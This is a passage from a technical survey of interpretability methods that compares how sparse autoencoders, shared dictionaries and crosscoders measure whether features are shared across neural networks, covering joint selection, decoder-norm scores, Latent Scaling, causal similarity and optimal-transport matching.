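The joint table would show P firing in all three networks, although two of them would have selected Q. A selected feature can fail to fire in a network only if its score there is negative, which explains why 0.2% of the features in one jointly selected version were not alive in every network.

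Joint selection does not fully determine the label profiles, because each network ranks the images by its own activations. With 64 of the 8,192 features active on each image, the average feature fires on about 880 of the 112,699 test images that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used in one of their experiments. If two networks fired a feature on the same 880 images but ranked them without any relation, their top 50 would share about three images. Their labels could still match well, because all 880 images may show similar things. The 0.80 therefore reflects both agreement between the networks and agreement imposed by the selection rule, and SPARC's results alone do not show how much comes from each. The versions with separate selection do not show this either, because Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained them that way from the start. A cleaner test would keep one jointly trained dictionary and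 change only how the networks select features afterwards.

### Letting each language model select alone

Ognev and colleagues ran that test in September 2026 on SharedSAE, their dictionary for four language models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo-2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained it on four million aligned text positions from educational web pages.

SharedSAE also adds up the models' scores, but first divides each model's list of scores by its Euclidean length, so that models with large activations do not dominate the total. In the example above, the normalized scores for P are 0.99, 0.32 and 0.32, and those for Q are 0.11, 0.95 and 0.95. Q now has the higher total, 2.01 against 1.63. When Ognev and colleagues added the raw scores in an earlier version, Gemma contributed 93% of the total, and Llama and OLMo-2 almost nothing.

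In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four, which prepares each model to work without the others. In the earlier version, when Gemma selected features alone, its reconstruction score was 0.16 without this training and 0.73 with it.

After training, they compared the 50 positions where a feature fires most strongly in each pair of models, once with joint selection and once with each model selecting alone. They did the same for SPARC, retrained on the same text. The USAE has no joint selection, and neither do the separate SAEs whose features they matched afterwards by correlation.

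| Dictionary | Median overlap, joint selection (of 50) | Median overlap, selecting alone (of 50) | Features measured when selecting alone | Features all four models select at a position (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 33.5 | 31.5 | 21,123 | 59.0 |
| SPARC | 34 | 0 | 28,982 | 49.2 |
| USAE | – | 28 | 13,065 | 49.5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | – | 13.5 | 31,742 | – |

With joint selection, SPARC looks as well aligned as SharedSAE. When each model selects alone, SharedSAE loses only two of its 33.5 shared positions, while SPARC's median number of shared positions drops to zero. With joint selection, the median correlation between the models' activation strengths is 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. It falls to 0.00 for SPARC and 0.79 for SharedSAE when each model selects alone.

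### What SPARC's zero means

The fall in the median from 34 to 0 overstates the difference, because the two medians cover different sets of features. Joint selection used only a small part of SPARC's dictionary, so the median of 34 covers 7,054 features, while the median of 0 covers 28,982.

Ognev and colleagues attribute the zero to this difference in breadth, not to general disagreement between the models. The pairwise scores discussed earlier fit this explanation, since the models agreed on the frequent features that Gemma also used. At a typical position, all four models still selected 49 of the same 128 features, nearly as many as in SharedSAE. Each model contributed between 21% and 28% of the total score, so no single model dominated the selection.

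This explanation is right about the frequent features, but Llama and OLMo-2 still disagree on most of the dictionary. Each used more than 30,000 of the 32,768 features when selecting alone, so nearly every feature was alive in both. At an average position, they had 60 of their 128 selected features in common, yet the median overlap across features was zero. The features they share at each position come mostly from the frequent core, while the median weights every feature equally.

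SPARC's core may be good enough for a researcher who wants to label the features that account for most of the activity, but the zero matters more to one who wants to reuse labels across the whole dictionary.

The comparison also isn't entirely fair to SPARC, which Ognev and colleagues trained for 8 passes over the data for these measurements. The USAE had 32, and SharedSAE trained until it stopped improving, after about 60. The USAE had a median of 0 after 8 passes and 28 after 32, although the second measurement also used more text and a stricter minimum count. Some of SPARC's disagreement could therefore disappear with longer training. The gap is also narrower in the earlier comparison of equally many frequent features, in which SPARC scored 19, SharedSAE 33, the USAE 28 and the matched SAEs 13.

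### Is SharedSAE's overlap also built in?

When each model selects positions independently, the selection rule no longer forces overlap, but training still encourages it. Cross-reconstruction trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations too. When Ognev and colleagues removed it from the earlier version, the median number of strongest positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10, with almost no change in how well each code reconstructed its own model's activations.

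They have better evidence that the overlap also reflects the models themselves. They trained a dictionary on the three models other than Gemma, then fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen3's and ran the mapped activations through Qwen3's existing encoder. Although Gemma had no encoder of its own, its features shared a median of 29.5 of their 50 strongest positions with the other models' features. Training a new encoder for Gemma raised the median only to 32. The map relies on paired text, so it introduces some agreement, but a linear map could not produce this much overlap unless the two models' activations already had a great deal in common.

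The overlap also appears on text the dictionary had never processed. On Wikipedia articles, all four models shared a median of 21 of their 50 strongest positions.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* reports a similar result for a different design, a dictionary that encodes several language models in a common activation space. The Jaccard index between two models' selections on matched inputs was between 0.59 and 0.61. At 0.6, two models that each select 32 features share 24 of them, or 75%, compared with 61% for a pair of models in SharedSAE. The index was just as high for OLMo, which the researchers had left out when training the dictionary. But the adapters that map the models into the common space are designed to make their activations alike, so this overlap too is partly a result of the design.

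Even in SharedSAE, the counts for some features suggest sharing where there is little overlap. The 925 rare, uncorrelated features mentioned earlier had a median effective number of models of 2.7, and only 6% scored below 1.5, so counts alone would suggest that more than one model uses nearly all of them. These features fire too rarely to matter much for reconstruction, but someone labelling the dictionary feature by feature would come across all of them.

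### Crosscoders have no firings for each model

Joint selection leaves each network with its own activation strengths. Crosscoders go further and give all the models a single code. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Researchers mostly use crosscoders for model diffing, which means finding what changed between two versions of a model, such as before and after chat training.

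A crosscoder adds up the encoder outputs of all the models and uses the result for every decoder:

$$z = \sigma\left(\sum_m W_m h_m + b\right), \qquad \hat{h}_m = D_m z$$

Here $h_m$ is model $m$'s activation vector, $W_m$ and $D_m$ are its encoder and decoder, and $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest features. Each feature has one activation per input, whichever model is responsible for it, so a joint table would put every input under "both fire" or "neither fires". Firing entropy, CFP and the Jaccard index would then be 1 for every feature, making them uninformative.

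Researchers therefore look at the decoders. Each feature has a decoder vector in each model, and if the vector is much longer in one model, they take the feature to belong to that model. A common score for a base model and its chat version is the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_{\mathrm{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

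It is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, 1 when the base vector is zero, and 0 when the chat vector is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify features as base-only at values up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 upward.

The length of a decoder vector, like a marginal count, summarizes each model separately. Reversing one model's vector would not change a score based on these lengths, just as shuffling a network's firings does not change its count. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. It reports 18,940 features with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, which it classified as shared. For many of these features, the two models' decoder vectors had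 a cosine similarity close to 0, and for some it was close to −1.

Two models trained separately can represent the same concept in unrelated directions, because their coordinates need not correspond, so a low cosine does not prove that the features mean different things. The result does show that equal lengths do not determine how the two vectors are related.

The score also depends on scale. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat model they studied, which shifted the scores of shared features above 0.5. In a dictionary like SharedSAE, where training keeps every decoder vector at length 1, the score would be 0.5 for every feature.

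### Shared features that look exclusive

Equal counts can make unrelated features look shared. Minder and colleagues showed the opposite mistake in crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, where decoder norms made some shared features look specific to one model.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and on mixed subjects, which made them hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues traced many apparently exclusive features to the L1 penalty that the original crosscoders used to keep their codes sparse. For each feature, the penalty is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. This penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

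The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, truly contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model and 0.9 to the base model, and each unit of decoder length $d$ adds 2 to the loss. For the chat model, training minimizes $(2-d)^2 + 2d$, which gives $d = 1$. For the base model, it minimizes $(0.9-d)^2 + 2d$, which gives $d = 0$ because the penalty outweighs any improvement in reconstruction. With the true lengths, $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ would be 0.78. After training it is 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

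The second is latent decoupling, in which the base model does represent the concept, but through other features. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1. The crosscoder could use one shared feature, with a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ for each unit of activation. It could also use two features that fire on the same inputs, one with a decoder vector only in the chat model and the other only in the base model. The penalty would again be 2, so using the shared feature would not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

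### Latent Scaling and the BatchTopK fix

To find such features, Minder and colleagues introduced Latent Scaling. It takes the contribution of a supposedly chat-only feature and asks how much of it is present in the base model's activations on the same inputs. The answer is the multiple $\beta$ of the contribution that fits those activations best. By least squares,

$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\; d_{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot h_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{\lVert d_{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

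where $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on input $x$. They compute $\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

This ratio requires paired inputs, unlike a decoder length. Shuffling the base model's activations among the inputs would change $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ but not the lengths of the trained decoder vectors.

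To tell the two problems apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the error, the part it failed to reconstruct. If the feature shows up in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it shows up in the reconstruction, other features are representing it, and the cause is decoupling. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

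Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the crosscoder with the L1 penalty failed this test. The proposed remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations in each batch. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a short but useful decoder vector to zero. Using two features for one concept also becomes wasteful, because they take up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ had correlations of 0.87 and 0.73 with the two ratios.

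The choice of crosscoder also affected how well $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ identified features that matter for the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring features of each crosscoder and added half of them at a time to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how far its predictions were from the real chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half with the highest $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ reduced this difference by 50% over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. But when they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful features that $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$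 had not identified.

The penalty can determine whether a crosscoder has any exclusive features. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from the language model Pythia 1.4B. Only those that penalized the sum of the two decoder lengths produced exclusive features, while those that used TopK or penalized the joint length of the two vectors produced none. If joint length means the length of the two vectors concatenated, penalizing it produces no exclusive features because removing a short base vector barely reduces the penalty. With a chat vector of length 1, removing a base vector of length 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only about 0.005.

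### How researchers use crosscoders in 2026

Many researchers have adopted BatchTopK but still sort features by decoder norm. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses BatchTopK because of the problems Minder and colleagues found. The paper compares models with versions fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as instilling a false fact, and ranks the features by relative decoder norm. It uses this ranking only as a first filter, then tests the top three features by adding them to the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes.

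Their work also shows that the bias can go the other way, towards shared features. A narrow change affects few inputs, so a crosscoder gains little by using one of its limited dictionary features to represent it, and instead learns features that both models use often. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a similar bias when comparing models with different architectures. Both groups respond by reserving part of the dictionary for features that are not shared, so the proportion of shared features in such a crosscoder is partly a design choice rather than a measurement.

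The boundaries between categories also differ from study to study. Minder and colleagues count features scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, while the comparison with the mixture-of-experts model used 0.3 to 0.7. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which combines TopK with a small L1 penalty, fits new boundaries for every training run, so the same score can count as shared in one run and exclusive in another. Kassem and colleagues use a different formula, dividing one vector's length by the sum of both lengths. By that formula, a score of 0.9 requires one vector to be nine times as long as the other, whereas a $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ of 0.9 requires only five times.

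None of these scores shows whether two models use a shared feature on the same inputs. Minder and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different inputs.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way to recover separate firings. They studied a training method in which a small language model, the student, writes solutions and a stronger teacher scores every token. Their crosscoder takes three inputs: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. Isolating one version of the student by leaving the other's input empty works poorly, because the two versions' activations differ by only 7 to 12% of their length. Training the crosscoder therefore fixes the sum of their two encoders but barely constrains the difference between them.

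Their solution, the swap readout, puts one student's activations into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activations in the third. Running the crosscoder once with the old student and once with the new one gives a separate code for each, and a researcher can use these codes to fill in a real joint table.

They applied it to three pairs of student and teacher, using three million tokens. No feature that fired at least ten times in one student was absent from the other, and between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But at an average token, about one in ten of the features active in either student was not active in both, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.9. If both students have the same number of active features, about 5% of each student's firings are on tokens where the other student does not fire that feature.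 The firing rates could not have shown this, because most features could have had the same rates with no overlap at all.

The true difference could be somewhat larger, because some of the overlap is built in, as it is with joint selection. The teacher's activations are the same in both runs and contribute equally to both codes. If that contribution is enough to make a feature fire, the feature fires for both students whatever their own activations are. Yu, Ye and colleagues' figures do not show how much of the overlap arises this way.

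## What firing on the same inputs leaves out

Overlap scores reduce each activation to a yes or a no and compare each feature only with the feature at the same index in the other network. A feature can fire on exactly the same inputs in two networks and still differ in how strongly it activates or how it affects their outputs. Overlap scores can also miss a concept that the networks share, for example because one network spreads it over several features.

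### How strongly the feature fires

Ognev and colleagues compare how strongly a feature fires in two models using the Pearson correlation between its activations. They include every text position and count the activation as zero wherever a model does not select the feature. They keep positions where the feature fires in only one model because these are real disagreements.

The zeros have a large effect on the result. Suppose a feature fires on 160 of 10,000 positions in each of two models, with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often:

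| | Jaccard index | Correlation over all positions | Correlation over co-fires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions, equal strengths | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Same positions, unrelated strengths | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Same positions, reversed strengths | 1 | 0.66 | −1 |
| 80 positions in common, equal strengths there | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1 |

In the third row, the feature is strongest in one model where it is weakest in the other, but the correlation is still 0.66 because the feature is inactive in both models at the same 9,840 positions. For a rare feature, a fairly high correlation may therefore reflect little more than the feature firing on the same inputs in both models. Shuffling one model's strengths among its own firings would give a useful baseline, since it leaves the set of firing positions unchanged. Ognev and colleagues tried comparing strengths only where both models fire, but dropped this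 comparison because it showed no signal beyond the ordinary correlation.

Suvorikova and colleagues use a similar score, the cosine mentioned earlier between two features' activations over all inputs. If $h_j(x)$ and $h_k(x)$ are the activations on input $x$, this activation similarity is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

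Activation similarity multiplies and squares the activations, so strong ones count for much more than weak ones. Suppose two features are both active at a strength of 10 on one input, and each also fires at a strength of 1 on 100 inputs where the other is silent. Their Jaccard index is 0.005, but their activation similarity is 0.5, because the one strong input accounts for half of each feature's sum of squared activations.

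Unlike the Pearson correlation, this score does not subtract the averages, so it can be high for unrelated features that fire on most inputs, as CFP can.

### Decoder vectors and effects on the output

Activation similarity and decoder similarity, the cosine between two decoder vectors, can take opposite extremes even when reconstruction is perfect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for two SAEs of the same network with two simple constructions.

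In the first example, the network's activations always lie along a single direction $g$, with varying strength $z$. Each SAE has one feature active when $z$ is at most 2 and another active when $z$ is above 2, and both have the decoder vector $g$. The first feature of one SAE and the second feature of the other have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

In the second case, the activations are $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Each SAE has two features, one with decoder vector $g_1$ and the other with $g_2$, which are always active together at strength $z$. The same comparison gives a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

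Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour needs to know what a feature does to the output. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define a third measure, causal similarity. They remove a feature's contribution on each input, record how the output changes, and compare these changes for two features. If the changes are small enough to treat as linear, and a fixed matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to the activations, the result is

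$$s_{\mathrm{causal}} = \rho_{\mathrm{act}} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

where $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the decoder vectors. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the causal similarity cannot exceed the activation similarity. Two features with an activation similarity of 0.3 have a causal similarity between −0.3 and 0.3. Features that are rarely active together therefore can't have similar effects input by input, but features that are always active together can have the same effect, unrelated effects or opposite ones.

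Even features with nearly identical decoder vectors can have opposite effects on the rest of the network. Suppose two features have decoder vectors in the directions $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the rest of the network responds only to $v$, removing one feature has exactly the opposite effect to removing the other.

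The bound holds only to first order, and removing a strong feature can be too large a change for the linear approximation. If the output responds differently on different inputs, the activation similarity has to be weighted by the size of the response. The bound also compares features within one network, though the same algebra would work for two networks if their outputs were comparable, such as scores for the same list of words.

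### Do shared features do the same thing in each model?

Ognev and colleagues tested this for their four language models with two scores introduced in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when a researcher amplifies the feature.

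In Gemma 2, few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another feature, which promotes the word "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about hair. A label based on the inputs that make a feature fire can therefore be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output.

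Across pairs of models in SharedSAE, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. Agreement about labels was much higher, with one label fitting all four models for 88 of the 90 features in the check mentioned earlier. In a separate evaluation, the clarity of a feature's description correlated at 0.91 to 0.93 across models. Its faithfulness, which measures whether changing the feature changes the behaviour described, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

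The score correlations are hard to interpret on their own because two models could have the same output score for a feature that promotes different words in each. Arad and colleagues' output score also comes from a single neutral prompt, which probably adds noise and lowers the correlation.

In a more direct test, Ognev and colleagues added a feature's decoder vector to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This understates the agreement, because two models can promote different words for the same idea. One feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

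Ognev and colleagues also steered the models with 12 shared features. Steering at the strength at which a feature is naturally active raised the share of texts that contained the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while steering with random features changed it by at most 4. Features for broad topics worked best. Features for month names and citation years did not work at any strength, although they had been labelled successfully. They conclude that the functional alignment is partial.

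Whole codes transfer better than single features. When Ognev and colleagues replaced one model's activations with a reconstruction from another model's code, the model kept on average 94% of the predictive performance it would lose if its activations were replaced by their mean. With a reconstruction from its own code, it kept 95 to 97%.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that models can share information without using it. They trained a linear classifier on one language model's activations to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, but removing the activation directions it relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers. The evidence that the models share this information is weak, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the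 time. The models could also store the same information in directions that the researchers did not remove.

### One feature with several counterparts

Comparing each feature only with the one at the same index in the other network, or only with its best match, understates sharing when one network divides a concept more finely. Suppose one SAE has a feature for animals, and another splits the same activity among features for dogs, cats and birds, which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the energy. By the square-root rule given earlier, their activation similarities with the animal feature are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Matching the animal feature only with the dog feature would miss half of its energy.

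Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of piles to another. Each feature in the first SAE is a pile whose size $a_j$ is its share of the SAE's total energy. Each feature in the second SAE has room for its own share, $b_k$. Moving one unit from feature $j$ to feature $k$ costs

$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k))$$

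which is 0 for features with proportional activity and 2 for features that are never active together. The transport plan is the set of amounts $P_{jk}$ that makes the total cost as low as possible while emptying every pile and filling every space. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a small penalty that spreads the amounts out and makes the plan unique. The fraction of feature $j$ that goes to feature $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

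For the animal feature, the plan sends 50% to dogs, 30% to cats and 20% to birds. It can also describe absorption. In the earlier example with 1,000 animal patches, the second SAE's dog feature represents both concepts on the 100 patches that show dogs. If the first SAE's features are always active at a strength of 1, this doubles the dog feature's energy from 100 to 200. Without the spreading penalty, the plan in units of energy is:

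| | Second SAE's animal feature (900) | Second SAE's dog feature (200) |
|---|---|---|
| **First SAE's animal feature (1,000)** | 900 | 100 |
| **First SAE's dog feature (100)** | 0 | 100 |

Half the energy in the second SAE's dog feature comes from the first SAE's animal feature, which shows that the dog feature has absorbed part of the animal feature.

The fractions can differ depending on which feature you start from, as they do when one feature fires on a subset of the other's inputs. In one comparison of two SAEs trained on a small story-writing model, each had a feature whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's energy.

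A high fraction does not prove correspondence, because the plan has to send all of a feature's energy somewhere even if the other SAE has nothing similar. Suvorikova and colleagues also report how much energy goes to partners whose matching cost is below a chosen threshold. That threshold is hard to set for features that split. If a feature splits into ten equal parts, the cost of each perfect assignment is 1.37, close to the cost of 2 for features that are never active together. A researcher who already suspects which features belong together may find it simpler to combine their firing sets and compare the result with the general feature.

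Splitting also affects shared dictionaries. SharedSAE has two features for the word "United", for example, so the number of shared features overstates the number of shared concepts. However, Ognev and colleagues found little sign that a feature in one model corresponds to a group of differently numbered features in another. When they predicted each feature in one model's code from only the feature with the same number in another's, they explained 69 to 74% of the variance. A method that could combine many features explained 66 to 70%. Since the more flexible method could in principle reproduce the simpler one, its lower score reflects the difficulty of fitting it. The test could therefore have missed small gains from combining features.

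### When the inputs cannot be paired

A researcher with a collection of photographs and an unrelated collection of articles cannot build a joint table, because no article corresponds to a particular photograph. They can only use marginal statistics unless they find paired data or compare the content directly.

The Iso-Energy Assumption of Dhimoïla and colleagues gives such a statistic a theoretical basis. They model an image and its caption as two renderings of the same list of concepts, so they expect a shared concept to have the same energy (average squared activation) on images as on text. Under this assumption, a feature with much more energy on images than on text does not represent a shared concept. Equal energy is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that fires on dogs in photographs and on tax law in articles can also have equal energies.

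The condition is necessary only if the assumption holds, which depends on the data. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 photographs show sky, but only 300 of 10,000 captions mention it. A feature that detected sky perfectly and at the same constant strength in both would have ten times as much energy on the photographs as on the captions.

Dhimoïla and colleagues' results do not show how well equal energies work alone, because their training penalty rewards similar codes for matched images and captions. Identical codes have equal energies, but so can dissimilar ones. In a synthetic test where shared concepts had the same direction in both kinds of data, the penalty raised the SAE's accuracy in recovering the true activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52. Where the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty, so the penalty did not seem to invent shared features. Dhimoïla and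 colleagues warn, however, that too strong a penalty can produce degenerate features.

The directions often differ in real models. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the feature in each SAE that best detected it. The cosine similarity between the image and text directions for the same object averaged only 0.489. They also prove that, when features are very sparse, an SAE with enough entries best reconstructs a concept whose image and text directions differ by using one feature for images and another for text. Each feature would then have no energy on the other kind of input, so both would fail the Iso-Energy test even though the model represents the concept in both images and text.

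If one feature has to represent both directions, the best compromise in Lee and colleagues' simplified single-concept model is a direction halfway between them. With a cosine of 0.489, this loses about 26% of the concept's energy. Lee and colleagues instead keep the two SAEs separate and match their features afterwards by how often they are active on the same image–caption pairs. When they used the codes to find an image's caption, the correct one came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE and 4.7% for a single SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty. The 4.7% figure may not apply to Dhimoïla and colleagues' original method, because Lee and colleagues tested the penalty on TopK SAEs and the original used a different type. Matching features afterwards also requires paired data. Shared dictionaries for several networks avoid the conflict over directions by giving each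 network its own decoder.

### Different images of the same concept

Paired data also raise the question of whether two networks share a feature if they fire it on different images of the same thing. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patches show dogs, and each network fires a feature on 500 of those and on nothing else. The label "dogs" then fits every firing in both networks, however many patches they have in common:

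| Patches on which both fire | Jaccard index | What the networks have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | The same dogs |
| 250 | 0.33 | Dogs, but no finer distinction |
| 0 | 0 | Dogs, but each network fires on a different half |

If each network fired on a random half of the dogs, independently of the other, they would fire together on about 250 patches. An association score would detect the shared concept, because that is ten times the 25 expected from their firing rates alone. Zero overlap could not plausibly happen by chance, so the networks must be responding to different kinds of dogs, for example puppies in one and adult dogs in the other.

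Whether the last case counts as sharing depends on the purpose. A researcher can reuse the label "dogs" but cannot use A's firings to predict B's. It makes sense to look for a narrower label that separates the two sets before accepting the broad one, because otherwise almost any two features could count as shared under a label as broad as "objects".

A joint table cannot settle this, because it would be the same if B fired on 500 keyboards instead of the other 500 dogs. The researcher needs information about what the images show. Label profiles like those computed for SPARC provide some, and would give a perfect score in all three rows. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) offers a method that needs no labels. The method represents each feature as a cloud of points in a common reference space, gives more weight to points where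 the feature is more active, and measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one cloud into the other. Two sets of dog images should be close together and far from keyboards if the reference space groups images that way.

Corresponding features in different models can detect the same broad content much more easily than they can fire most strongly at the same positions. Ognev and colleagues sorted text positions into ten content categories and chose the five features in each model that best detected each category. They then measured how well the corresponding features in the other models detected the same category. SharedSAE's features kept all of their accuracy, and those of separately trained SAEs matched by correlation kept 97%, even though the matched SAEs' median overlap of strongest positions was less than half of SharedSAE's. The category test covers only the best detectors,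 but used alone, it would show almost no difference between the two methods.
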